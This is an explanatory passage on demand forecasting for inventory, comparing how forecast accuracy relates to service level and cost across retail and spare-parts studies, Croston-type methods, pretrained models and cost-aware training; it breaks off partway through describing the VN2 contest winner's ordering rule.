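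When shortages are expensive, forecast accuracy is less closely linked to service level, because the shop needs to estimate a high quantile of demand, while the usual accuracy measures reward a good estimate of the median or mean. For this reason, *Product sales probabilistic forecasting*, by Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues, uses the M5 data to test ways of estimating the upper part of the sales distribution.

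### Better forecasts that change nothing

A small improvement in forecast accuracy may have no effect when goods come in packs, because the shop may order the same number of packs with either forecast.

The trade site Demand Planning describes a 2024 study that tested how often this happens. The study took about 130 sets of M5 forecasts, including the top 50 point forecasts, the top 50 probabilistic forecasts and about 30 standard benchmarks. It applied them to weekly ordering with a three-day lead time, using realistic pack sizes, profit margins and service targets from other sources. This produced more than 9.4 million cases from over 32,000 time series.

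When one forecast had a lower MAPE than another, the result was:

| Effect of the more accurate forecast | Share of cases | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| No change in the order | 80% | – |
| Better financial result | 12.6% | +$8,376 |
| Worse financial result | 7.3% | −$3,251 |

The shares were similar for the MAE, RMSE and wMAPE. Greater accuracy was profitable overall, but it made the result worse in more than a third of the cases where it changed the order. These losses offset 39% of the gains. The article incorrectly gives this reduction as about 28%, which is the losses as a share of gains and losses combined.

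The 80% shouldn't be taken as typical, because most of the forecasts came from the top of the same competition and may have differed little from one another, and the lead time and review interval were short. A company replacing a poor forecast, or ordering from overseas, would probably see its orders change more often. The study also measured money rather than service, and a more accurate forecast could have served customers better while losing money on extra stock.

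### Other recent tests

In a master's thesis, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Demand Forecasting & Inventory Management*, Eka (2025) also used M5 data and found that accuracy and service improved together. The best model, a neural network called the Temporal Fusion Transformer, had an average RMSE 21.8% lower than that of the best statistical method. In a simulation that reordered whenever stock fell to a set point, the stockout rate was 6.4% with the neural network and 10.9% with the best statistical method. An accuracy gap this large is much more likely to affect service than the small differences between leading competition entries.

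Forecasting methods can also rank differently on cost and service. *Deepbullwhip* (2026) compared four methods in a simulated supply chain with several stages, averaging results across 1,000 runs of artificial demand. DeepAR, a neural network that produces probabilistic forecasts, had the lowest total cost, at 1,718, compared with 1,743 for the naive method and over 1,900 for both a moving average and exponential smoothing. But its fill rate at the first stage was 50%, compared with 70–80% for the other methods. DeepAR saved money by making orders steadier further up the chain.

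Some reports from retail practice can't separate the effect of the forecast from that of the ordering rule. Szabłowski won the VN2 contest with a total cost 13.2% below the organisers' benchmark, but the winning entry differed from the benchmark in both its forecast and its ordering rule. Zalando (2026), the online fashion retailer, reports that its replenishment system achieved a fill rate of 91.1%, well above human benchmarks. This result is for the whole system, so a better ordering rule could account for much of the gain.

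Many retail comparisons still concentrate on accuracy. In *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2025) scored five machine-learning models on daily sales of hygiene products at a large retailer in south-eastern Europe, mainly to support pricing. When they trained the models separately for each product group on the original data, two tree-based models, LightGBM and XGBoost, had almost the same RMSE (1.440 and 1.441). XGBoost had the lower MAE but underestimated demand more (a demand bias of −0.067, compared with −0.018 for LightGBM). A planner who picked XGBoost for its lower MAE and left the safety stock unchanged would probably hold less stock and run out more often.

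### When accuracy is a fair guide to service

Forecast accuracy is a better guide to service level when demand is regular, but regular demand isn't enough to make it reliable. In a sample of M5 products with few zero-demand months in the test period, Chin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 between accuracy and service level across their 38 methods. Planners can rely on accuracy more when several other conditions also hold.

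A difference in accuracy should be large before it is used to choose between methods. On the M3 data, the bottom three methods were about 10% worse on MASE than most of the others, and they also did badly on stock and service. The leading methods were within 2–4% of each other on MASE, but their order on the combined score was different. It is reasonable to use accuracy to shortlist models and then simulate the stock for each of them.

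The models should also have similar biases. In the Walmart test, a difference in bias of 0.09 units a day, about 5% of average demand, was enough to reverse the fill-rate ranking of the two best models. The planner can use earlier data to correct the biases before comparing the models, or compare their service at equal stock.

The accuracy measure should cover the same period as the order. With a 12-month lead time, the safety stock depends on the error in total demand over the 12 months. Of the eleven M3 methods, ETS ranked third on MASE, which averages monthly errors, but sixth on the variance of its errors in the 12-month total. Simple smoothing ranked fifth on MASE and second on that variance.

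The measure should reflect the relative costs of shortages and leftover stock. If they cost about the same, the MAE is a sensible choice. If a shortage costs several times as much, the pinball loss at the target quantile is a better guide, as long as packs are small compared with a typical order. If a product sells three units a week and comes in packs of 24, the pack size will probably affect service more than the choice between two good forecasts.

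## What comparisons on spare parts have found

Accuracy is a poorer guide to service for spare parts than for retail goods. In Chin and colleagues' comparison of 38 forecasting methods, the simulated depot completed more orders with methods that ranked near the bottom on accuracy than with more accurate ones. Several of the low-ranked methods are versions of Croston's method, which researchers have tested on spare parts for decades and which tends to overestimate demand.

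### Why Croston's method forecasts too much

A planner who uses Croston's method keeps two running estimates for each part: the size of a typical demand and the gap between demands. Whenever someone requests the part, the planner moves both estimates a fraction α of the way towards the latest figures. The forecast is

demand per month = estimated size / estimated gap.

In months without demand, nothing changes.

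For the workshop's hydraulic filter, suppose α is 0.2 and the estimates after the first demand are 3 filters per request and 3 months between requests. Three months later, mechanics ask for 5 filters, which raises the estimated size to 3.4. Two months after that, they ask for 2 filters, and the estimates become 3.12 filters and 2.8 months. The forecast is now 3.12/2.8, or about 1.1 filters a month. It stays at that level until someone asks for another filter, even if that takes years.

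Croston believed that the method was unbiased, but *On the bias of intermittent demand estimates* (Syntetos and Boylan, 2001) corrected his derivation. The bias arises because the method divides by an estimate of the gap between demands. Suppose customers always take 6 units and the gap averages three months, so demand averages 2 units a month. If α is 1, the forecast depends only on the latest gap. A gap of one month gives a forecast of 6 units a month, and a gap of five months gives 1.2. Those two gaps average three months, but the two forecasts average 3.6 instead of 2. *Forecasting of Intermittent Demand* (Syntetos, 2001) calculates that the average forecast over all possible gaps is 3.3 units, which is 65% too high.

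A smaller α averages over more gaps and reduces the problem. If p is the average gap, the bias as a share of mean demand is approximately

α/(2 − α) × (1 − 1/p).

With an α of 0.15 and a three-month gap between demands, Croston's forecast is about 5% too high. The usual correction, the Syntetos-Boylan approximation (SBA), multiplies it by 1 − α/2, here 0.925, which leaves it about 2.5% too low. In *The accuracy of intermittent demand estimates*, Syntetos and Boylan tested SBA on 3,000 series from the car industry and found it more accurate than Croston's method, simple smoothing and a 13-month moving average.

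Croston's method can over-forecast by far more than this formula predicts. In *Intermittent demand forecasting: an empirical study on accuracy and the risk of obsolescence*, Babai, Syntetos and Teunter (2014) tested the method on 5,000 Royal Air Force parts. Demand averaged 1.34 units a month, and the forecasts were too high by 0.41 units, or 31%. With their smoothing settings, the formula predicts at most 11%. (Two of the paper's table captions seem to have been swapped, and these figures follow the text.) For the contractor's parts in the study by Chin and colleagues, the correction reduced the average over-forecast over twelve months only from 8.9 units to 7.3.

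Falling demand probably explains some of the rest. When customers stop ordering a part, Croston's method and SBA both keep the forecast from busier times. A later variant called TSB, after Teunter, Syntetos and Babai, replaces the estimate of the gap between demands with an estimate of the probability of a demand, updated every month, so its forecast falls during quiet spells. On the contractor's parts it over-forecast by 4.5 units.

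### Earlier tests on car and aircraft parts

Syntetos and Boylan (2006) simulated stock control for 3,000 items with four forecasting methods and concluded that SBA performed best. Syntetos's thesis gives detailed results for a similar test on 3,000 car parts, with monthly reviews and lead times of one to five months. The table shows the thesis's results for a 95% fill-rate target, averaged over three lead times and four smoothing settings. Excess stock is the average percentage by which a method's stock exceeded the lowest stock among the four methods for the same part.

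| Method | Fill rate | Excess stock |
|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing | 96.5% | 35% |
| Croston | 95.2% | 10% |
| 13-month moving average | 95.0% | 8% |
| SBA | 94.6% | 8% |

Simple smoothing gave the best service but needed far more stock. SBA needed slightly less stock than Croston's method and left slightly more demand unmet. SBA had the lowest stock for more parts than the moving average did, but the moving average, which the company already used, was at least as good on average stock and unmet demand. Demand was not very intermittent, as half of the parts had a demand at least every 1.3 months on average.

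*Forecasting intermittent demand* (Teunter and Duncan, 2006), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2009, compared methods on a harder test, 5,000 Royal Air Force parts with about one demand a year and an average lead time of nine months. Forecasting zero for every month gave a lower average error than any of the usual methods, on both absolute and squared errors. The true mean gives the lowest expected squared error, but an estimate based on a handful of demands can be so far from it that zero does better.

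They then set order-up-to levels from four years of data and tested them on the next two. The zero forecast gave the worst service. Croston-type methods came closest to the targets, followed by a bootstrap, then simple smoothing and the moving average. In the published version, they also compared the stock held, and Croston's method and the bootstrap were again clearly better.

Every method fell short of its service target in the first version of the test. Teunter and Duncan traced the problem to the timing of orders. Under their stocking rule, a demand triggers each order, so the stock has to cover that demand as well as any that follow. Suppose a part has a lead time of nine months and a demand for 10 units every ten months on average, or 1 unit a month. The usual calculation expects 9 × 1 = 9 units of demand during the lead time. Counting the triggering demand separately gives 10 + 8 ×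 1 = 18. This change brought service much closer to target for Croston's method, SBA and the bootstrap. It doesn't work with simple smoothing or a moving average, because neither estimates the size of a demand.

The master's thesis *Comparing spare parts demand forecasting methods* (Hasani, 2023) shows that a forecast of zero can have the lowest measured error. Of nine methods, quantile regression had the lowest mean absolute scaled error on seven of eight datasets. For the Royal Air Force parts, the method forecast zero every time, so the simulated depot held no stock and supplied nothing.

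These tests mostly compare methods that lead to different amounts of stock. Babai and colleagues instead plotted backorders against stock for each method, so that the methods could be compared at the same level of stock. For the Royal Air Force parts, Croston's method left the fewest backorders at a given level of stock, although it was the most biased of the methods plotted. For the 3,000 car parts, the curves for Croston's method, SBA, TSB and simple smoothing almost overlapped. Among car parts with falling demand, TSB did best, as its designers had intended. Among Royal Air Force parts with falling demand, Croston's method still did best, which surprised the researchers.

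### Thirty-eight methods and 20,330 orders

Chin and colleagues (September 2026) tested a much wider range of methods and counted complete customer orders as well as individual parts. They used 81 months of demand from the contractor, keeping the last 12 for testing. The 38 methods included simple averages, classical statistical methods, methods designed for intermittent demand, machine learning, and four pretrained models, which have learned from many other time series and can forecast a new part without further training.

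In the main test, the researchers used the same stocking rule with every method, set an 80% target for each part, and replayed the 20,330 orders for 3,828 parts.

The rank correlation between accuracy over the six-month lead time and the share of orders completed was −0.555, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.78 to −0.26. The correlation stayed negative for every target from 70% to 95% and for lead times from one to twelve months.

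The 38 methods include several near-copies, such as three moving averages and two sizes of one pretrained model, so they provide less evidence than 38 independent methods would. The correlation was −0.88 when the researchers kept one method from each of eight classes, and −0.81 when they used the average of each class instead. Eight points is a small sample, but the near-copies evidently didn't create the negative correlation.

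The next table combines the study's accuracy and service results for the eleven methods whose stock it reports. Lower error scores are better. Chronos-Bolt and Moirai are pretrained, like TimesFM. ADIDA sums monthly demand over longer periods, forecasts those totals and divides the forecasts back into months.

| Method | Error score | Rank out of 38 | Orders completed | Stock (naive = 1) | Fleets with at least 80% of orders completed |
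|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 1.04 | 8 | 54.4% | 0.37 | 2% |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 0.90 | 3 | 56.7% | 0.54 | 2% |
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 1 | 55.8% | 0.96 | 12% |
| Naive | 1.15 | 11 | 62.7% | 1.00 | 15% |
| LightGBM | – | – | 77.1% | 1.16 | 51% |
| TSB | 1.51 | 15 | 79.3% | 1.22 | 56% |
| SBA | – | – | 84.7% | 1.36 | 80% |
| Moirai | 3.32 | 34 | 71.9% | 1.38 | 54% |
| Croston | 3.38 | 35 | 85.8% | 1.42 | 88% |
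| Hybrid | 3.52 | 36 | 90.3% | 1.47 | 90% |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | 37 | 90.6% | 1.49 | 93% |

If the planner cares only about stock and completed orders, nine of the eleven methods are not dominated by any other. TimesFM is one of them because it needs the least stock, and ADIDA is another because it completes the most orders. ADIDA completes two-thirds more orders than TimesFM but needs four times the stock, so a planner can't tell from the table alone which is better.

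On orders completed and stock held, Chronos-Bolt dominates the weighted moving average, since the depot completes slightly more orders with 44% less stock. LightGBM, TSB and SBA all dominate Moirai. When accuracy is added as a third objective, the weighted moving average is no longer dominated, because it has the lowest error. Moirai is still dominated, because TSB beats it on all three objectives.

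Six of the 38 methods met the study's illustrative target of completing at least 80% of orders for at least 80% of fleets. The table includes four of them (SBA, Croston, the hybrid and ADIDA) but omits ETS and a machine-learning method called TwoStageML. The paper gives the stock for all six as 1.2 to 1.5 times the naive method's. The lowest figure among the four in the table is 1.36, so either ETS or TwoStageML must have met the target with the least stock, about 1.2 times the naive method's.

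### How much of the gain is extra stock

Stock explains a large part of the difference in service. Across the eleven methods in the table, rankings by stock and by orders completed have a correlation of 0.94. This may overstate the link, because extreme cases are overrepresented in the table. Among the nine methods in the table with a published error score, the correlation between accuracy and service is −0.93, compared with −0.555 across all 38 methods.

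Extra stock doesn't explain all the differences in order completion, though. SBA and Moirai lead to almost the same amount of stock, but the depot completes 85% of orders with SBA and 72% with Moirai. The weighted moving average and the naive method are also close on stock, yet the depot completes 7 percentage points more of its orders with the naive method, despite that method's higher error. The differences within these pairs come from which parts the depot stocks, because a surplus of one part can't complete an order that also needs another.

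Larger safety factors didn't close the gap for TimesFM or the weighted moving average either, and scaling up TimesFM's forecasts was an expensive way to improve service. The published table has only one point per method. Separating the effect of more stock from that of better-placed stock would require a trade-off curve for each method, like those Babai and colleagues plotted.

### Why the three datasets disagree

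Chin and colleagues repeated the comparison on samples of 500 Royal Air Force parts and 250 Walmart products from the M5 competition. Neither dataset records complete orders, so they used their item-level measure of service. Zeros made up only about 5% of the Walmart data in the test period, compared with the 33% shown here for the full history.

| Data | Months without demand | Variability of demand sizes (squared coefficient of variation) | Correlation between accuracy and service |
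|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 70% | 2.46 | −0.58 |
| Royal Air Force | 90% | 0.63 | −0.17 |
| Walmart | 33% | 0.22 | +0.36 |

A correlation of −0.17 across 38 methods could easily be due to chance, so the Royal Air Force result is best read as showing no clear relationship.

The researchers attribute these results to bias. On the contractor's parts, the most accurate methods tended to forecast too little, while Croston's method, SBA and ADIDA forecast too much, partly in months without demand. Walmart's products had few such months, so this error mattered much less, and the more accurate methods also gave better service.

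Bias also explains why the pretrained models' results differed. TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt under-forecast the contractor's demand by 7 to 8 units over twelve months, while Moirai over-forecast it by 8.8, about as much as Croston's method. Moirai led to better service than the other two but was much less accurate. Planners therefore can't assume that a pretrained model will be accurate or that it will lead to too little stock.

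The explanation works less well for the Royal Air Force parts. They have even more months without demand than the contractor's parts, and the biases look similar, at about −7 to −8 for the pretrained models and +2 to +8 for the Croston family. Chin and colleagues say that the positive and negative biases roughly balance on the Royal Air Force parts, but they also seem to balance on the contractor's parts, where the correlation is strongly negative. To check whether the number of zeros was responsible, the researchers picked contractor's parts as sparse as the Royal Air Force ones, and the correlation was still between −0.42 and −0.47.

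Another possible cause is the variability of demand sizes. It is highest for the contractor, lower for the Royal Air Force and lowest for Walmart, and the correlations fall in the same order. When a customer may suddenly want ten times the usual quantity, stock above the average forecast is more useful. Three datasets are too few to settle the question, especially since the accuracy calculations differed. The researchers pooled errors from several forecast dates for the Royal Air Force, while the order-level result for the contractor used a single date.

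### How far to trust the negative correlation

The error score is unusual and could make Croston-type methods look worse than they are. For each part, the researchers divided the method's error by that of a reference forecast, which assumes that average demand over the last three months will continue. They then averaged the ratios across parts. Suppose the reference is wrong by 1 unit for a washer and 50 for a seal, while another method is wrong by 6 and 10. The other method's ratios are 6 and 0.2, which average 3.1, so it would appear three times as bad as the reference even though its total error is 16 units instead of 51.

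When the reference forecast is exactly right, the score uses the error in units without scaling it. If a part has had no demand for three months and has none in the next six, a forecast of 4 units enters the average as a score of 4. Croston's method keeps forecasting demand in such cases, whereas a short moving average falls to zero along with the reference. The rankings barely changed when the researchers used different reference forecasts, but that check didn't test adding up the errors before dividing. Adding them up first did change which methods were most accurate, and the paper gives no order-level correlation on that basis.

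The researchers prove that a higher forecast raises the stock target if all methods estimate the same spread of errors. In the comparison, each method used its own estimate, so bias may not explain all of the differences in service.

When each method had its own cost-minimising safety factor, the correlation was weaker, at −0.28, with a p-value of 0.09. This doesn't establish that accurate methods give worse service once a company has adjusted its stocking rule, but it is no evidence that they give better service either. Because the safety factors were chosen to minimise cost, a method with lower service could still have been cheaper. Comparing accuracy with total cost would therefore be more useful, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

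All the order-level evidence comes from one contractor and one year. In the simulation, the contractor's customers couldn't accept part of an order, so every missing item was more damaging than it would be in a shop. The artificial data that the researchers released gave similar item-level correlations, from −0.41 to −0.61 in five further versions. The researchers modelled those data on the contractor's, so the similar correlations show that the result is repeatable, but not what another company should expect.

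### Truck parts and the cost of accuracy

Fukuhara and colleagues (January 2026) measured total cost instead of completed orders, counting storage, ordering, transport, rush orders and penalties for poor service. They simulated truck dealers whose parts wear out at random, with some parts failing more often in summer or winter. Their 48 scenarios combined four fleet sizes, three ranges of part lifetime and four patterns of fleet growth, one of them no growth.

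| Method | MAE | RMSE | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croston | 0.52 | 0.67 | 740,000 |
| Random Forest | 0.43 | 0.59 | 750,000 |
| ARIMA | 0.53 | 0.68 | 750,000 |
| SBA | 0.51 | 0.66 | 780,000 |
| TSB | 0.57 | 0.73 | 780,000 |
| XGBoost | 0.43 | 0.60 | 820,000 |
| Support vector regression | 0.50 | 0.64 | 840,000 |

Croston's method had the lowest cost, although its MAE was about a fifth higher than XGBoost's. XGBoost cost 11% more. The researchers conclude that greater accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce costs, and this comparison supports their conclusion.

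They also write that the most accurate models don't necessarily minimise cost and that classical methods can be substantially cheaper. The results for Random Forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, weaken that broader claim. The model had the lowest RMSE, tied with XGBoost for the lowest MAE, and cost only about 1% more than Croston's method, so a planner who chose by RMSE would have picked nearly the cheapest method. Two other classical methods, SBA and TSB, both cost more than Random Forest.

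Within each scenario, the correlation between error and cost averaged −0.16 for MAE and −0.06 for RMSE, so the two were barely related. Pooling all the scenarios can produce a positive correlation, because dealers with more trucks have both larger errors and higher costs. That correlation reflects dealer size and doesn't help in choosing a forecast.

Two features of the set-up may have helped Croston's method. In three-quarters of the scenarios the fleets grew, so a model trained on the first two years would tend to forecast too little for the third, and some upward bias would help. The researchers also tuned the models to minimise MAE, which favours low forecasts when demand is intermittent. XGBoost might have led to lower costs if they had tuned it for cost.

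The paper gives no margin of error for the costs, so the small gap between Croston's method and Random Forest could be due to chance. The simulator also calculates fill rates, but the published comparison reports only total costs, so a company with a service target would still need to find out whether Croston's method saved money by preventing shortages or by holding less stock.

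## Changing a forecast or its training to meet a service target

A planner whose most accurate model gives poor service can still keep it. The table lists six possible changes to the stocking rule, the forecast or the model's training, from least to most invasive.

| Change | What it needs | What it can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the safety factor | A record of past service against the target | Stock levels for items whose bias differs from the average |
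| Correct the bias | Enough past errors to tell bias from chance | Accuracy scores such as the MAE |
| Forecast the quantile to stock | A long history or many similar items | The forecast's usefulness for budgets |
| Fit the model's settings to inventory results | A realistic simulation of the stocking rule | Accuracy, and the usual tests for choosing a model |
| Train the model on cost | Unit costs and specialised training software | Forecasts, if the costs are wrong |
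| Learn order quantities directly | Plenty of regular data | The separate demand forecast, which no longer exists |

### Recalibrating the safety factor

If service has been below target, the planner can raise the safety factor without changing the forecast. The new factor can be calculated from past errors. For each past protection period, the planner subtracts the forecast from actual demand and divides by σ. For a 90% cycle service target, the factor is the 90th percentile of the results. This method allows for errors that don't follow a bell curve and for a bias that all items share.

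Adjusting the safety factor works less well when forecast biases differ between products. Suppose the coffee shop also sells a tea with the same demand as its coffee, an average of 40 packets a week, and its model forecasts 37 for the coffee and 43 for the tea. With the usual factor of 1.28, cycle service averages 88%. A factor of 1.38 raises the average to the 90% target, but cycle service is 84% for the coffee and 96% for the tea.

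### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction multiplies each forecast by past demand divided by past forecasts. For the coffee, this factor is 40/37, or about 1.08. But planners can mistake chance for bias, especially with slow-moving items. The part that sells 3 units in 30% of months has an average demand of 10.8 units a year, but in a quarter of years customers ask for 6 units or fewer. Applying the correction to an unbiased forecast after such a year would cut it by at least 44%.

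Pooling many items gives a steadier estimate, but every item then gets the same multiplier. Chin and colleagues tested multipliers from 0.5 to 2 on TimesFM's forecasts for 500 of the contractor's spare parts, using their item-level measure of service.

| Multiplier | Scaled error | Service | Stock value (unscaled = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | 52% | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.859 | 58.5% | – |
| 1 | 0.945 | 63.6% | 1 |
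| 1.39 | – | 67.7% | 1.76 |
| 2 | – | 72% | 3.1 |

Accuracy was best when the forecasts were multiplied by 0.75, while service kept improving up to a multiplier of 2. A multiplier of about 1.39 removed most of the bias, but it raised service by only 4 percentage points while increasing stock by 76%. Doubling the forecasts more than tripled the stock, because customers take roughly the same number of units regardless of the forecast and most of the extra stays in the depot.

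The return was probably poor partly because the bias was uneven across parts. In a sample of 500 parts, TimesFM forecast too much for 51%, even though its total forecast was well below demand. A single multiplier adds stock for those parts too. Separate multipliers for groups of similar parts might do better if each group has enough history.

### Recentring a pretrained model

Chin and colleagues also corrected a bias inside Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Amazon. Before forecasting, Chronos-2 puts every series on a common scale:

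scaled demand = (demand − average) / standard deviation.

It forecasts on this scale and converts the result back into units. When most months have no demand, the average is close to zero, and the researchers suspected that this pulled the forecasts down. They instead used the average and standard deviation of only the nonzero months. For the typical part, the nonzero average was about five times the overall average.

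Demand for the workshop's hydraulic filter, for example, averaged 1 a month over the ten months, with a standard deviation of 1.67. In the three months with demand, the average was 3.3 and the standard deviation 1.25. A scaled forecast of 0 therefore converts to 1 filter a month with the original method and 3.3 with the new one. The actual increase is smaller because the new method also changes the model's inputs. A month without demand becomes −2.7 on the new scale instead of −0.6, so the model produces different scaled forecasts. Across all the contractor's parts, the average six-month forecast rose from 6.5 units to 8.9.

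| | Original Chronos-2 | Recentred |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled error | 0.831 | 0.948 |
| Bias, units over six months | −2.52 | −0.10 |
| Item-level service, 90% target | 77.5% | 92.0% |
| Complete orders | 54% | 63% |
| Fleets with at least 80% of orders completed | 5% | 15% |

The change needed no retraining. It raised item-level service from 60.7% to 77.8% on Royal Air Force parts, so the gain isn't limited to one contractor.

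The gain from recentring is still not a reason to choose Chronos-2 for this contractor. The recentred model completed 63% of orders, about the same as the naive method in the 38-method comparison, where SBA completed 85%. The study also doesn't report how much stock the recentred model held, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from holding more stock. Recentring also changes the spread of the forecasts, so some of the improvement may come from larger safety stocks. Multiplying every Chronos-2 forecast by about 1.35 would also remove the average bias and would be a useful comparison, but the published results don't include it.

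The researchers had first tried fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the contractor's data. None of the 31 fine-tuned versions was more accurate than the original. The researchers suggest that training on data with about 70% zeros may push a model towards forecasting zero. They compared these versions on accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether training on the cost of shortages would have helped.

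### Forecasting the quantile to stock

A planner who knows the service target can train a model on the pinball loss at the matching quantile and stock the amount it forecasts. The forecast should be for total demand over the protection period, and it replaces a separate safety stock.

In one experiment, Chin and colleagues replaced Chronos-2's usual forecast with its 90% quantile. Item-level service rose to 94.6%, slightly above the recentred model's 92.0%, but the scaled error rose to 3.603, more than four times the original. Their stocking rule multiplies a monthly forecast by seven and then adds safety stock, so this version seems to have had two buffers, one from the quantile and one from the safety stock. The first seems to have been inflated, because monthly quantiles add up to more than the quantile of total demand over the same months.

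A higher forecast doesn't always improve service, because the extra units may go to the wrong parts. The researchers also tested a hurdle model, which separately forecasts whether demand will occur and how large it will be. When they used the 90% quantile for the size, the six-month forecasts averaged 18.2 units, about twice the recentred model's 8.9, but service was lower, at 88.1% compared with 92.4% in the same run. When they instead used a quantile of the hurdle model's full distribution, it needed about 1.6 times as much stock as recentring to reach 85% service.

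A finance department that wants expected sales can't use a quantile forecast, so the company has to keep a mean forecast as well. The company also needs a new quantile whenever the service target changes, and a model trained on a single quantile can't supply it. A model that forecasts the whole distribution can supply both the mean and the new quantile.

### Fitting the settings to inventory results

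All the changes so far leave the model's own settings alone or fit them to past demand in the usual way. Kourentzes and colleagues instead chose the settings that brought simulated service closest to the target. They used simple exponential smoothing, whose two settings are the starting level and the smoothing fraction α. For each pair of values, they ran the company's stocking rule over past weeks and calculated

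(target cycle service − achieved cycle service)².

A search algorithm then tried other values until the result stopped improving.

They compared this with fitting the same model to minimise the squared errors of its one-week-ahead forecasts. The table shows the change for 229 household and personal-care products in the test year.

| Lead time | Service target | Error in total lead-time demand | Average size of bias |
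|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 90% | +8.6% | −32% |
| 3 weeks | 95% | +8.6% | −48% |
| 3 weeks | 99% | +15.7% | −62% |
| 5 weeks | 90% | +2.8% | −26% |
| 5 weeks | 95% | +3.1% | −37% |
| 5 weeks | 99% | +8.9% | −53% |

(The paper's text puts the loss of accuracy at no more than 9%, which overlooks the 15.7%.)

The new settings came closest to the service targets and gave the best trade-off curves between stock and unmet demand, with a larger advantage at the five-week lead time. The researchers also tried minimising squared errors over several weeks instead of one. This reduced errors in total lead-time demand by 1% to 3%, but the change in bias ranged from a 3% reduction to an 11% increase, so measuring accuracy over the right period was not enough to remove the bias.

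For one product, the usual fit gave an α of 0.033, and the inventory fit gave 0.356. The higher value makes the forecast more erratic, but the forecast catches up quickly when demand shifts, so it is too high or too low for less time. In the researchers' formula for errors over several weeks, going from 0.033 to 0.356 also raises the safety stock for a three-week lead time by 34%, even if one-week errors stay the same. Some of the improvement in hitting the target could therefore have come from a higher safety factor, though the better trade-off curves suggest that this wasn't the whole benefit.

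The method has practical drawbacks. A small change in α often leaves the number of shortages the same, so achieved service changes in steps. The search can get stuck where service stays flat or settle on a poor solution, so the researchers started it from many different points. High targets also leave few shortages to learn from. A 99% target allows about one in the 121 weeks of history used for the first fit, so the settings can depend on a single week.

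Planners also can't use information criteria, a standard way of choosing between models. These weigh how well a model fits against how many settings it has, and they are designed for models fitted to past demand in the usual way. The forecast also now depends on the stocking rule, so if the company raises its target from 95% to 99%, its demand forecast changes even though customer demand hasn't. Kourentzes and colleagues consider this an advantage because the forecast suits the decision, but it would be a nuisance for anyone else who uses the forecast.

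Soeseno, González and Chen (2023), in *Streamlined Framework for Agile Forecasting Model Development towards Efficient Inventory Management*, train many versions of a model in the usual way, simulate the stock levels that would result from each, and pick a version by measures such as the stockout rate and the number of days goods stay in storage. This approach is less demanding because it needs no special training method, but the planner can only choose among versions that ordinary training has produced.

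### Training on cost

Trying out values works for two settings but not for a neural network with thousands. Training a network requires software that can calculate how a small change in each setting would affect the result. Zhou, Arık and Wang (2023), in *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management*, made this possible for an order-up-to rule. If customers wait for backorders, the stock at any moment is

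stock = forecast of lead-time demand when the order was placed + safety stock − actual demand since then.

A negative result means backorders. For example, with a forecast of 120 bags of coffee, 30 bags of safety stock and demand of 165, a shop is 15 bags short. If each missing bag costs 9 and each leftover bag costs 1, a forecast one bag higher would have saved 9. If demand had been 110, that extra bag would have cost 1. Training adjusts the network's settings in proportion to these amounts, so a shortage raises future forecasts much more than a surplus lowers them.

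With only these two costs, the method is equivalent to using the pinball loss on total demand, after allowing for the safety stock. Zhou and colleagues also add a cost for variation in orders, which the pinball loss can't capture. Training a network on all three costs discourages forecasts that fluctuate sharply.

Tests of the method used the M3 industry series and 90,193 series of grocery sales from the Favorita chain, with many combinations of unit costs. Training on inventory results often did better than training on standard accuracy measures. The largest gains were 54.0% for a neural network and 45.7% for a very simple model.

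The simple model multiplies demand from one season earlier by a constant, and training can change only that constant. Its gain of up to 45.7% therefore came from choosing a better multiplier, which a planner could do in a spreadsheet. Before paying for a network trained on cost, a company should adjust the bias and safety factor of an ordinary forecast to the same costs and compare the two.

Training on cost also builds the costs into the forecast. If the company has overestimated the cost of a shortage, the forecasts will be too high, and correcting them means retraining, whereas with a separate safety factor the planner changes one number. The stock formula also fails when sales are lost, because stock can't fall below zero and a shortage in one week doesn't carry over to the next.

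### Learning order quantities directly

The most radical change is to stop forecasting demand and have the model output the quantity to buy, based on recent sales, promotions and the stock on hand and on order. For goods that last one period, this quantity is simply a quantile forecast of demand. The problem is different when this week's order affects next week's stock, because there may be no simple formula for the best order.

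van der Haar, Wellens and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised learning for integrated forecasting and inventory control*, developed an approximate way to train such models for three hard cases: lost sales, perishable goods, and buying from two suppliers. When the pattern of demand was stable, the models did about as well as the best existing rules of thumb. When the pattern changed over time, they did better for perishable goods if known factors such as promotions drove demand. With lost sales or two suppliers, they did better only if demand was also smooth.

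Van der Haar, Sagaert and Boute (2025), in *Integrating Forecasting and Inventory Decisions Using Machine Learning*, tested direct ordering at three large Belgian food companies. It cut costs substantially for products with smoother demand but raised them for products with erratic or lumpy demand. The editor of Foresight, the forecasting journal that published the study, adds that better forecasts didn't necessarily lead to better inventory decisions.

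The two studies share two authors, so they aren't fully independent, but they agree on where the method works. A likely reason is that steady sales provide more evidence about the right order size, since each week's sales can be compared with the last order. For a product with lumpy demand, the right order depends on a few large demands, and a model can easily overfit them or fail to account for them.

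Direct ordering also makes mistakes harder to trace. When a shop runs out, a planner with a separate forecast can check whether the forecast was too low or the safety stock too small. Chin and colleagues kept the two stages separate for a similar reason. Companies that run spare-parts depots need rules they can explain, audit and adjust for each equipment fleet.

### The VN2 contest

Szabłowski won the VN2 contest using separate stages. Nicolas Vandeput ran the contest in late 2025, according to Foresight (2025). Over six weekly rounds, entrants ordered for 599 retail series at a cost of 1.0 per lost sale and 0.2 per leftover unit. Entrants could have trained a model directly on those costs, but Szabłowski trained the forecasting model on squared error and chose its settings by MAE.

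The model, a set of decision trees built with the CatBoost software, forecast sales for each of the next three weeks. An order placed at the end of one week was available at the start of the third week after that, so the ordering rule had three steps:

1. Start with the stock on hand, add the deliveries due in the next two weeks and subtract the forecast sales for those weeks, never letting the stock fall below zero.
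2. Set the target for the third week:

   target = forecast + 0.967 × φ × √forecast.

3. Order the difference between the target and the projected stock, or nothing if the stock is already high enough.

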